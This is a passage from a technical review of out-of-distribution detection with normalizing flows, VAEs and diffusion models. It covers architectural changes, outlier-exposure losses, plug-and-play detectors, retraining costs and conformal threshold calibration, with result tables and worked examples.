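One experiment compared three masks in flows of the same size, each with eight coupling layers. With the usual checkerboard mask, MNIST digits had higher likelihood than the FashionMNIST training domain, and SVHN had higher likelihood than CelebA. A mask that updates alternate halves of the image narrowed the gap but did not close it. With the cycle mask, FashionMNIST had higher average likelihood than MNIST, but CelebA was still slightly below SVHN.

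The other change is a bottleneck, which forces the network that computes each layer's scale and shift to compress its input into $l$ numbers halfway through. With a small $l$, the network cannot reproduce its input in detail, so it has to rely on what images in the training set have in common. In flows trained on FashionMNIST with $l = 10$, the predictions for MNIST digits began to resemble clothing.

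On FashionMNIST, reducing $l$ from 100 to 10 lowered the likelihood of MNIST and left the likelihood of FashionMNIST unchanged. This is the most direct evidence here that changing the architecture can improve detection without worsening the model's fit to its own data. The result may not extend to harder data. On CelebA, where $l$ ranged from 150 to 30, the bottleneck reduced the inversion, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

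Kirichenko and colleagues present these results as histograms, without AUROCs, which prevents a precise comparison with other methods. They show samples from the modified flows but do not measure the samples' quality. They suggest that the properties that help flows generate sharp images can hurt detection, which would make some trade-off likely.

### InFlow's gate

Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, add what they call an attention mechanism to a flow. It is a switch $c(x)$ that equals 1 for inputs judged to be ID and 0 for all others. Every coupling layer multiplies its log-scale and shift by $c(x)$:

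$$v_2 = u_2 \odot e^{\,c(x)\,s(u_1)} + c(x)\,t(u_1)$$

Here $u_1$ is the half that the layer copies, $u_2$ is the half it changes, and $v_2$ is the result. If $c(x) = 1$, this is an ordinary coupling layer. If $c(x) = 0$, the layer changes nothing, so the whole flow returns the image unchanged. The log-likelihood is then the log-density of the raw pixel values under a standard Gaussian, which is at most about −2,823 nats for a 32 × 32 colour image. The design gives ID images higher log-likelihoods than this, because their log-scales are never negative and add to the total.

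The switch is a statistical test on a batch of images:

1. An encoder reduces 250 ID images and 50 test images to 32 features each.
2. The maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of points are, compares the two groups.
3. The test shuffles the 300 images between the groups 100 times and recomputes the discrepancy each time.
4. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a larger discrepancy than the real grouping, $c = 0$ for all 50 test images.

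So the test accepts or rejects each batch before the images reach the flow, and the flow mostly converts that result into a high or low likelihood. The test should wrongly reject about 5% of ID batches, so if the flow added nothing, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 test images against CIFAR-10 training images would be $0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.525$. Kumar and colleagues measured 0.529, which fits this interpretation.

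With CIFAR-10 as ID data, InFlow had an AUROC of 1 against SVHN, CelebA and several simpler datasets. In the same table, likelihood regret had an AUROC of 0.763 against SVHN and PNG correction had 0.919, but those methods classify one image at a time, while InFlow classifies a batch. Batches are much easier to classify, as the typicality test's results showed. Against TinyImageNet, InFlow's AUROC was only 0.556, even with batches of 50 images. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the two datasets' classes and to the detail lost when the images were shrunk.

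Training InFlow maximises the ordinary likelihood with $c = 1$, so nothing in the loss helps separate ID from OOD inputs. The switch $c$ could also be attached to an already trained flow.

### Flows that rebuild images from a few numbers

A flow's latent vector has as many entries as the image, although natural images probably vary in far fewer ways. Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection using normalizing flows on the data manifold*, train a flow to put the important information into the first $d$ latent entries. During training, they set the remaining entries to zero, run the flow backwards, and compare the rebuilt image $\tilde{x}$ with the original:

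$$\text{loss} = -\log p_\theta(x) + \lambda\, C(x, \tilde{x})$$

Here $\lambda = 100$ and $C$ is a reconstruction error, either the squared error or the Huber function, which penalises large errors less because it grows only linearly for them. The architecture stays the same. The loss also serves as the detection score, so an image counts as OOD if it is unlikely or if $d$ numbers are not enough to rebuild it.

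The table shows AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with squared error and $d = 10$. LSUN here means photographs of bedrooms.

| OOD data | Ordinary Glow | Retrained flow | Glow with PNG correction | Retrained flow with PNG correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.002 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.016 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.921 |
| CelebA | 0.486 | 0.688 | 0.558 | 0.566 |
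| LSUN | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.779 | 0.667 |

Retraining fixed the inversion for digits and clothing but not for house numbers. Even the success on digits depends on the settings. The AUROC on MNIST was 0.008 with the Huber function and the same $d$, and also 0.008 with squared error and $d = 500$. Choosing the right setting would require OOD data.

The high figure for SVHN comes mainly from PNG correction, which works on an unchanged flow. The figure was 0.921 for every $d$ and both error functions, so it doesn't depend on how well the flow learned to rebuild images. For flows trained on SVHN, the combination reduced the AUROC against CIFAR-10 to about 0.08, compared with 0.99 for an ordinary Glow using likelihood alone.

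Razavi and colleagues report likelihoods of about 3.52 bits per dimension for their flows on CelebA, compared with 3.98 for the denoising normalizing flow, an earlier method of the same kind. They give no figure for an ordinary Glow, so their results don't show how much the extra loss term reduces likelihood.

### VAEs with another loss or prior

Changing a VAE's loss has had mixed results. On the corrupted images described above, Viviers and colleagues compared an ordinary VAE with one trained with an added adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell reconstructions from real images. The AUROC rose from 0.489 to 0.602 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.393 to 0.401 on ImageNet-200. The detection score also changed, adding the adversarial loss and using a different reconstruction error, so even the CIFAR-10 gain may not come from the training.

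The tilted VAE changes the prior instead. A standard Gaussian prior has its highest density at the origin, so the KL term pulls the latent vectors of all images towards one point, while good reconstruction requires them to stay apart. The tilted prior multiplies the Gaussian by a factor that grows with distance from the origin:

$$p(z) \propto e^{\tau\|z\|} \, e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$$

The exponent $\tau\|z\| - \|z\|^2/2$ is largest where $\|z\| = \tau$, so the density peaks on a sphere of radius $\tau$ instead of at a point. The encoder can spread ID images over this sphere without lowering their prior density, while an OOD image placed well inside or outside the sphere gets a low prior density. However, the encoder isn't trained on OOD images, so nothing forces it to place them away from the sphere.

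A tilted prior requires retraining the VAE because the encoder and decoder learn to fit it, while Resultant's fitted prior can be added to an already trained VAE.

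## What does training on examples of outliers achieve?

The penalty that Chali and colleagues add to a flow's loss uses only ID data, so training gives the model no information about what OOD images look like. Outlier exposure adds examples of outliers to the training data and penalises the model for scoring them too highly. Nobody knows in advance which OOD data a detector will receive, so the method is useful only if it also improves detection of OOD images unlike the training outliers.

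### The margin loss

For a density model, Hendrycks and colleagues add a margin term to the ordinary likelihood loss. For one ID image and one outlier, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(x_{\text{in}}) + \lambda \max\{0,\; d - \log p_\theta(x_{\text{in}}) + \log p_\theta(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels and $\lambda$ is a weight. The margin term is zero once the outlier's log-likelihood is at least $d$ below the ID image's. Suppose the ID image has a log-likelihood of −7,376 nats and the outlier −5,087, which are the averages for photographs and house numbers under the CIFAR-10 Glow discussed earlier. With 1,024 pixels, the margin term is $1024 + 7376 - 5087 = 3313$. Training then pushes the two likelihoods in opposite directions until the outlier is 1,024 nats less likely than the photograph.

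A model with one parameter shows what a training step does. Let the model be $N(\mu, 1)$, with an ID example at 0, an outlier at 1, a margin of 1 and $\lambda = 1$. Ignoring a constant, the negative log-likelihood of $x$ is $(x - \mu)^2/2$. At $\mu = 0$ this is 0 for the ID example and 0.5 for the outlier, so the margin term is 0.5. The gradient is 0 for the ordinary loss and 1 for the margin term, so a step of size 0.1 moves $\mu$ to −0.1 and reduces the margin term to 0.4. Further steps bring $\mu$ to −0.5, where the margin term reaches zero.

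The ID example's negative log-likelihood has risen from 0 to 0.125, so the fit is slightly worse. But the negative log-likelihood of an input at −1, on the side with no training outliers, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, so the model now assigns it the same likelihood as the ID example.

### An autoregressive model before and after exposure

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10. They then fine-tuned it with the margin loss for two epochs, using outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of 32 × 32 pictures from the web. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of this collection, so the researchers removed their images from the outliers. The table shows AUROCs with likelihood as the detection score.

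| OOD data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Artificial blobs | 0.932 | 0.995 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.764 | 0.909 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Rademacher noise | 0.442 | 0.565 |
| Average | 0.658 | 0.837 |

Training on outliers removed the inversion on SVHN, but the detector is still poor. To catch 95% of the SVHN house numbers, it has to flag 87% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. It is also barely better than chance at detecting Rademacher noise, in which every value is one of two extremes chosen at random, even though this noise looks nothing like a photograph.

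Outlier exposure also helped language models detect out-of-distribution text. Adding a loss term that makes predictions on outlier text more uniform raised the average AUROC from 0.812 to 0.992 for a word-level model and from 0.775 to 0.863 for a character-level one.

### Is the objective or the architecture at fault?

These gains came without any change to the network, which suggests that PixelCNN++ was always able to tell the datasets apart. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the same question for flows in the capacity experiment mentioned earlier, in which RealNVP learned to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. They maximised

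$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{ID}} \log p_\theta(x) - \frac{1}{N_{\text{out}}} \sum_{\substack{\text{outliers with} \\ \log p_\theta(x) > c}} \log p_\theta(x)$$

where $N_{\text{out}}$ counts only the outliers still above the floor $c$. Without a floor, the flow could improve the objective forever by making outliers ever less likely. They set $c$ to −100,000 for colour images, more than thirteen times as far below zero as the photograph in the example above.

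The flow separated the datasets in all three pairs tested (CIFAR-10 and SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and FashionMNIST and MNIST), whichever dataset served as the outliers. So the architecture doesn't prevent a flow from detecting the house numbers in SVHN, but the ordinary training objective doesn't require it to.

The architecture still matters. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, kept the ordinary likelihood objective but replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. The AUROC for separating FashionMNIST from MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, although the fit worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension. Outlier exposure constrains a flow's density near the outliers, but elsewhere the density still depends on the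 architecture. This would explain why RealNVP, after learning to reject SVHN, gave CelebA faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

### What an outlier loss adds to a likelihood ratio

One can also train a background model on the outlier dataset and leave the original model unchanged. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images give images nearly the same likelihood ranking, with rank correlations above 0.96. Most of the likelihood therefore reflects features common to all natural images, such as smooth patches. To cancel the effect of these features, they take the log-likelihood under the ID model, $p_{\text{in}}$, and subtract the log-likelihood under a general model, $p_g$, trained on a million Tiny Images. A low difference suggests that the image is OOD. The ID model is a fine-tuned copy of the general model,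 much like the fine-tuned language models discussed earlier.

The two models need the same architecture. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the outliers, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.939 when the general model was also a Glow, but only 0.166 when it was a PixelCNN++.

They then added an outlier loss to the training of the ID model:

$$L_o = -\lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\log p_g(x_{\text{out}}) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x_{\text{out}})}{T} \right)$$

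Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $T = 1000$ and $\lambda = 6000$. The loss takes the same difference with its sign reversed, treats it as the output of a classifier, and trains that classifier to recognise outliers. Likelihoods can differ by thousands of nats, which would saturate the sigmoid without the division by $T$. If both models assign an outlier the same likelihood, each extra nat under the ID model adds 3 to the loss. If the ID model's likelihood is 1,000 nats lower, each extra nat adds 1.6, and at 5,000 nats lower it adds only 0.04. The penalty per nat therefore shrinks gradually as the gap grows, whereas the margin loss becomes zero at a fixed gap.

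The table shows AUROCs for Glow with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data. "Last scale" uses only the part of the log-likelihood from Glow's final stage, which works on a coarse 4 × 4 grid and responds more to whole objects. When Glow is trained without an outlier term, it is an ordinary Glow and "last scale" is a plug-and-play score.

| Outlier term in training | Detection score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
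|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Likelihood | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.693 |
| None | Last scale | 0.929 | 0.600 | 0.828 |
| None | Ratio | 0.939 | 0.668 | 0.892 |
| Margin loss | Likelihood | 0.842 | 0.723 | 0.820 |
| Margin loss | Last scale | 0.842 | 0.717 | 0.820 |
| Margin loss | Ratio | 0.965 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| Ratio-based loss | Likelihood | 0.955 | 0.849 | 0.949 |
| Ratio-based loss | Last scale | 0.964 | 0.854 | 0.951 |
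| Ratio-based loss | Ratio | 0.986 | 0.845 | 0.941 |

The ratio already uses Tiny Images through the general model, so its rows show the gain from also using these outliers in the loss. The gain is about 0.05 on SVHN and LSUN, and 0.18 on CIFAR-100. After training with the ratio-based loss, likelihood alone does about as well as the ratio except on SVHN, so a user could drop the general model after training.

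Detection depends heavily on the choice of loss. The margin loss worsened the last-scale score on SVHN and the ratio on LSUN, and with this loss, detection also dropped sharply late in longer training runs. The ratio-based loss was more stable, but it can drive an outlier's log-likelihood to minus infinity, so Schirrmeister and colleagues remove such images from the training batch. They don't report bits per dimension for flows trained with the outlier loss, so it is unclear how much worse these flows fit ID data.

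*Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows* (2022) builds the comparison into the distribution that the flow learns. The target density is proportional to the ID density minus the density of a contrastive dataset where that difference is positive, and is zero elsewhere. For example, where the ID density is 0.3 and the contrastive density is 0.1, the target is proportional to 0.2. The detection score is again the negative log-likelihood.

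### Outliers made from ID data

Someone without a suitable outlier dataset can try to make one, most simply by adding noise or blur to ID images. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried noise with a classifier, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD data no better than before. They also tested outliers from a generative adversarial network trained to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. For CIFAR-10, these raised the average AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, while fine-tuning with real outliers raised it to 0.972.

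Newer methods produce more realistic outliers. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023) fits a flow to the features of ID objects and samples from its low-likelihood region. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses generative models to repaint images into outliers close to the ID data, then fine-tunes CLIP on them. *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (2024) uses a diffusion model for outlier training and adds a distillation step to preserve the classifier's accuracy on ID data.

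All three methods improve classifiers or object detectors, and they may not suit density models. For instance, sampling outliers from the low-likelihood region of a flow on pixels would do little about inversion, because the house numbers the flow needs to learn about lie where its likelihood is high.

Choi and colleagues object to synthetic outliers in general because no single way of damaging images can represent all OOD data. Their brightness experiment, described earlier for background models, also tested random network distillation, which trains a network to reproduce one random network's output on ID images and another's on blurred copies. The detection score is the distance between the trained network's output and that of the first random network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of perturbation and tested it on CelebA faces. On faces at 1.8 times the original brightness,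 the AUROC was between 0.893 and 0.950. At 0.4 times, it was between 0.037 and 0.075, which means that every version rated nearly all of the dark faces as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

This is good evidence against using only noise or blur as outliers. It is weaker evidence against outlier exposure in general, which Choi and colleagues define broadly enough to include both detectors. The evidence is weaker because neither detector is a density model trained with a margin loss, the experiment varies only the brightness of one OOD dataset, and real outliers are more varied than blurred copies.

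*Improving out-of-distribution detection in normalizing flows with synthetic outliers* (Zhao, Ding and Zhang, 2026) applies synthetic outliers directly to flows. A brightness test like the one above would be a useful check on any such method, because brightness is easy to change and the change need not resemble the perturbation used in training.

### Does the gain carry over?

Training on outliers from one narrow dataset may do little to help a model detect other outliers, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with flows. More varied outliers helped more in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, where a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUPR was 0.785 with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes and 0.851 with thirty. Adding more classes beyond that hardly helped. An SVHN classifier trained with outliers from Tiny Images also got better at detecting emojis, although those outliers were mostly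 natural photographs.

For density models, the best test is to change the ID data and keep the same outliers. The table compares the likelihood ratio with and without the ratio-based outlier loss. Its last column shows results for an ordinary image classifier, with no density model, that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained to tell ID images from Tiny Images.

| ID / OOD | Ratio | Ratio with outlier loss | Classifier |
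|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.939 | 0.986 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.668 | 0.845 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.892 | 0.941 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.874 | 0.822 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.528 | 0.598 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.89 |

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the outlier loss helped most against CIFAR-10, which comes from Tiny Images, the same collection as the training outliers. Against SVHN, the dataset least like those outliers, it lowered the AUROC by 0.052, but the standard deviation over three runs was 0.031, so part of the drop may be chance. Tiny Images may also be too similar to CIFAR-100 to be of much use as outliers. The general Glow encodes CIFAR-100 images at 3.43 bits per dimension, the same as a Glow trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch.

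The classifier is better than either ratio at distinguishing one CIFAR dataset from the other, so detecting similar photographs doesn't require a density model if one has examples of the outliers. The density models are better on SVHN, perhaps because the likelihood retains some information about images that neither dataset covers, whereas the classifier learns only the boundary between the two.

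So the gain carries over to other photographs fairly reliably, and to more unusual inputs only some of the time.

### Why detectors that saw no outliers look worse

The best detection score depends partly on the density of the OOD data. Training outliers provide an estimate of that density, which a plug-and-play detector that uses only ID data lacks. If the OOD data in a benchmark resemble the training outliers, the model trained on those outliers has an advantage, but its benchmark result is weak evidence of how it would handle other data.

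The earlier one-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. In it, a model pushed far to the left detected OOD data on the right better than the correct model did. Training on outliers from the right would tend to produce such a model, which would then score better than the correct model on a benchmark with OOD data only on the right. If the benchmark also included OOD data on the left, the pushed model's average AUROC would fall to 0.50, while the correct model would still average 0.86.

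Published results on CelebA probably show a milder version of this. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the ratio with the outlier loss scored 0.961 on faces, while SITN, for which Bomatter and colleagues use no OOD data, scored 0.671. Tiny Images probably contains many pictures of people, so the exposed flow could have learned that faces are OOD. The two studies may also have resized the faces differently, which can greatly change results on this pair. On SVHN, the gap was much smaller (0.986 against 0.946), and SITN did far better than the exposed PixelCNN++.

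Newer plug-and-play detectors can match flows trained on outliers, even when the ID and OOD photographs are similar. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the diffusion detector DUO scored 0.876 with only rotated and flipped ID images as stand-ins for OOD data. Schirrmeister and colleagues' best result without class labels was 0.868, reached by also training the general model with CIFAR-10 images as its outliers. DUO uses a newer kind of model, so this comparison doesn't show that training on outliers is useless. A diffusion model trained on outliers might do better still, and a fair test would use classes absent from its training outliers.

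## What does leaving the model unchanged save, and what does it still require?

A plug-and-play detector avoids the training run that penalties, new architectures and outlier exposure all require. Bomatter and colleagues needed about 20 hours to train each of their flows on 32 × 32 images. Testing WAIC, which uses an ensemble of five models, added about 400 hours. Fitting DoSE to one of these flows requires computing the likelihoods of 10,000 images, which takes about an hour at their reported speed.

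An unchanged model produces the same samples and likelihoods as before. This matters if the model is also used for something else, because papers on training-time methods rarely report how retraining affects either. Users can also replace the detector later without changing the model. They only need to compute the new detection score on the calibration images.

A plug-and-play detector also doesn't need the original training data or code. Typicality and DoSE normally fit their statistics on the training images, but Bomatter and colleagues found that held-out ID images worked about as well. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, typicality scored 0.803 with held-out images and 0.790 with training images, and DoSE scored 0.812 and 0.802. The detector still needs some ID data. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the model's own samples were a poor substitute in the typicality test.

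The number of ID images used varies widely. Bomatter and colleagues used 5,000 for CIFAR-10, DUO used 500, and *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 80 to 150. A retrained model also needs calibration images, because changing the loss does not set a threshold.

### Access to the model

Detectors differ in what they need from the model:

| What the detector needs | Examples |
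|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the input | Typicality, PNG correction |
| Latent vector | SITN |
| Predicted noise at chosen noise levels | DiffPath, GEPC |
| Gradient with respect to the input | Approximate mass |
| Gradient with respect to the parameters | ROSE |
| Activations of an internal layer | DUO |

A hosted model that returns only generated images supports none of these. The owner could offer likelihoods or predicted noise through an interface without releasing the weights, but computing gradients or reading internal activations usually requires the weights.

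Computing gradients also takes time and memory. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) notes that automatic differentiation would roughly double the computation needed by its detector, DiffPath, and use much more memory. DiffPath instead estimates the curvature of an image's path to noise from the differences between the network's predictions at neighbouring noise levels, which it has already computed.

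Retraining requires more access than any of these detectors does. It needs the weights (unless training starts from scratch), working training code, enough in-distribution data to preserve the model's fit and, for outlier exposure, a set of outliers.

### When does retraining pay for itself?

Retraining has a one-off cost, while a detector's computation recurs for every input. The following example uses assumed costs:

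- One network evaluation takes 0.01 seconds.
- The fixed model's detector needs ten evaluations per input.
- The retrained model needs one evaluation per input.
- Retraining takes 20 hours, or 72,000 seconds, on the same processor.

The retrained model saves 0.09 seconds per input, so it breaks even after

$$\frac{72{,}000}{0.09} = 800{,}000 \text{ inputs}$$

A hospital that checks 1,000 images a day would take more than two years to reach that number, while a website that checks a million a day would take about 19 hours.

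The break-even point depends mostly on how much compute retraining takes. It would fall to 20,000 inputs if half an hour of fine-tuning were enough, and rise to 4 million if finding a good penalty weight took five full training runs.

The example assumes that both detectors work equally well and that retraining reduces the number of evaluations, which it often doesn't. A diffusion model retrained on new ID data still needs about ten evaluations if DiffPath supplies the score, so retraining would never save as much computing time as it used. Likewise, the continuous flows of Bomatter and colleagues take about 0.36 seconds per likelihood, and retraining them with another loss would not change how the likelihood is computed.

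### One checkpoint for several ID datasets

The savings grow if one model can serve several ID datasets. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning by Erasing*, trained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. It learned to predict the central 16 × 16 patch of an image from its surroundings. Training took 48.3 hours on one graphics processor. To use the network with a new ID dataset:

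1. Compute the negative log-likelihood of the central patch for every ID image, and fit a density to these values.
2. Do the same for a group of test images.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the two densities, and flag the whole group if it is large.

With groups of five images, the AUROC was between 0.912 and 0.997 on eight dataset pairs drawn from MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-10. It was only 0.641 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, even with groups of ten. These figures are a poor guide to performance on single images, which are much harder to classify than groups. The method is only partly plug-and-play because the first user needs a model trained with a special objective. Later users can reuse its checkpoint.

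The score depended heavily on the network's training data. For CelebA against SVHN, with groups of ten, the network trained on ImageNet scored 0.990, while one trained on CelebA scored 0.585.

DiffPath uses an ordinary diffusion model, so it needs no special training objective. With a network trained on ImageNet, its curvature statistic had an AUROC of 0.965 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.856 for the size of the network's predictions. But two different datasets may have the same statistics. Heng and colleagues illustrate their theory with two Gaussians centred on $a_0$ and $a_1$, whose statistics are proportional to the lengths of these vectors. They conclude that the statistics should grow as the Gaussians move apart. But if $a_1 = -a_0$, the lengths are equal at any distance, so DiffPath could not distinguish the Gaussians.

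*Geometry over Density* reduces the amount of ID data. Its detector, UFCOD, uses one diffusion model trained on CelebA for every task. It adds noise to an image at ten levels and computes two numbers from the network's predictions: the sum of their squares, and the sum of the squared changes from one level to the next. It does the same for a reference bank of 150 CIFAR-10 images, 100 SVHN images or 80 CelebA images. The detection score is a smoothed version of the distance to the nearest reference:

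$$s(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{-d_i/T}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to reference $i$ and $T = 0.5$. If one reference is at distance 1 and all the others are far away, the score is about 1. If ten references are at distance 1, the score falls to $1 - 0.5 \ln 10 \approx -0.15$, so an image with many close references is rated as more familiar than an image with only one.

UFCOD's average AUROC over 12 pairs was 0.937. The paper's main comparison puts the baselines at a disadvantage because they were trained on CIFAR-10, even when the ID data are house numbers or faces. The paper's other results allow a fairer comparison, with baselines trained on the right ID dataset. The table averages each detector's AUROC over four OOD datasets.

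| ID dataset | UFCOD | DiffPath | Best other baseline, trained on the ID dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.544 |
| SVHN | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.992 |
| CelebA | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.843 |

UFCOD loses its lead on SVHN, where several methods beat it, including plain likelihood from a model trained on SVHN (0.990). The baselines' low scores on CIFAR-10 may reflect weak reimplementations, since the best of them, multiscale score matching, did far better in experiments by Rouzoumka and colleagues. Comparing UFCOD with DiffPath is more useful because they use similar statistics. The comparison suggests that about 100 reference images can replace a density fitted to tens of thousands. Neither detector can separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, with AUROCs of 0.547 for UFCOD and 0.590 for DiffPath.

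UFCOD chooses its references to cover the ID data well, which requires a larger pool of ID images to choose from. Li and colleagues do not give the size of that pool. Someone with only 100 images would have to use them all, but this should reduce detection performance only slightly. In a test with a simpler score, choosing references at random lowered the average AUROC only from 0.878 to 0.868.

The paper's explanation for UFCOD is less convincing than its results. The network was trained on CelebA faces, and these had the highest average sum of squares, at 5.62, compared with 4.21 for CIFAR-10 and 3.87 for SVHN. According to the paper's explanation, unfamiliar images should produce the larger predictions because the network is unreliable on them. UFCOD still works because it flags values far from the references in either direction.

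### Medical images

Abdi and colleagues compared reuse with retraining on six medical datasets, including blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays, with images resized to 128 × 128 pixels. One version of their detector used a diffusion model retrained for each in-distribution dataset, and the other reused a model trained on one of two large datasets, PathMNIST or TissueMNIST.

The reused models did better than the retrained models on near-OOD images, which are unfamiliar classes from the same dataset (average AUROC 0.833 vs. 0.778), but worse on far-OOD images, which come from other datasets (0.937 vs. 0.983). Much of the far-OOD gap probably comes from the Covid-19 dataset, where the reused model scored 0.707, compared with at least 0.956 on each of the other five.

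The choice of checkpoint had a larger effect. The table shows near-OOD AUROCs for networks trained on different data.

| Network trained on | Blood cells | Pneumonia X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.597 | 0.456 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.886 | 0.738 |
| PathMNIST | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| All the colour MedMNIST datasets | 0.775 | – |
| All the greyscale MedMNIST datasets | – | 0.597 |

A model trained on ordinary photographs was a poor choice here, although ImageNet had been the best training set for Xing and colleagues. Training on many medical datasets combined also gave worse results than training on PathMNIST alone. Abdi and colleagues recommend a large dataset from the same domain with consistent content, but a user can't tell from this advice alone which of two medical checkpoints will work better.

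Reusing a model can also reduce the need for in-distribution data. In a blood-cell experiment, the model trained on about 90,000 PathMNIST images beat models trained on fewer than 10,000 healthy blood-cell images. The retrained model began to catch up only at around 10,000 images. Reuse may therefore be the better option for a rare condition or a small hospital, even if computing time is free.

The detector takes 55 milliseconds per image with five evaluations, compared with 940 milliseconds for a reconstruction method with 100 evaluations.

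### OOD relative to the reference data

Reusing a checkpoint changes the meaning of "out-of-distribution" from unlike the training data to unlike the reference bank. The network is used only to compute the measurements. With CIFAR-10 references, for example, UFCOD should accept photographs of trucks and flag faces, even though its network was trained only on faces. It does this well, with an AUROC of 0.965 against CelebA.

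Replacing the references redefines what counts as familiar, which is convenient for monitoring the inputs to another system. But a test of whether the generative model itself can handle an input needs references that represent the model's own training data.

The reference bank also has to include rare kinds of ID input. If a legitimate type of image makes up 1% of the data, a random bank of 100 images has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of containing none. The detector may then flag every image of that type as OOD. A mislabelled OOD image in the bank can also lead the detector to accept similar images as ID.

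### Setting the threshold from ID data

One way to fix the false positive rate is to convert the detection score into a p-value, using $n$ calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ from held-out ID images:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of } s_i \ge s(x)}{n + 1}$$

The detector flags $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. With 99 calibration images and a target of 5%, it flags an image if at most four calibration scores are at least as high as the image's own. The calibration images must be separate from those used to fit the density or build the reference bank, because otherwise their scores would be too low.

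If the calibration images and new ID images come from the same distribution, the false positive rate is 5% on average over all possible calibration sets. A user has only one such set, and its images may make the threshold too high or too low. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that the resulting false positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. The table shows what this means for a 5% target.

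| Calibration images | Range containing 90% of false positive rates |
|---|---|
| 99 | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 499 | 3.5% to 6.7% |
| 4,999 | 4.5% to 5.5% |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) checked this on SVHN by splitting its extra images into separate calibration sets of 10,000. The rates varied between sets almost exactly as the Beta distribution predicts.

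The Beta distribution also gives a much tighter guarantee for SITN than the earlier one. With 2,500 images used to set the threshold, the earlier margin was about 2.7 percentage points because it covered every possible target rate at once. For a 5% target chosen in advance, the margin is about 0.7 points at the same 95% confidence.

Lower false positive rates require more calibration images. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector with 99 calibration images can't have a target below 1%. A target of 0.1%, which would be reasonable if OOD inputs are rare, requires at least 999. Even then, the actual false positive rate is between 0.005% and 0.3% for 90% of calibration sets.

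OOD images hidden in the calibration set cause a different error. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they usually make a detector flag too few images, but can raise its false positive rate if they have lower outlier scores than ID images. Likelihood inversion produces these lower scores.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images are OOD and the threshold is set to flag the top 50. If the OOD images all have the highest scores, the detector flags almost no ID images but misses about half of similar OOD images. If the OOD images all have the lowest scores, the top 50 are all ID, and the false positive rate is 50 out of 900, or 5.6%.

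### When the ID data drift

These calculations assume that ID data stay the same after calibration. In high dimensions, a small change can move the false-positive rate far from its target. Suppose ID data follow $N(0, I)$ in 3,072 dimensions and a detector's threshold is set to flag the longest 5% of vectors. If the variance of every coordinate then rises by 2%, the same threshold flags about 20% of ID vectors.

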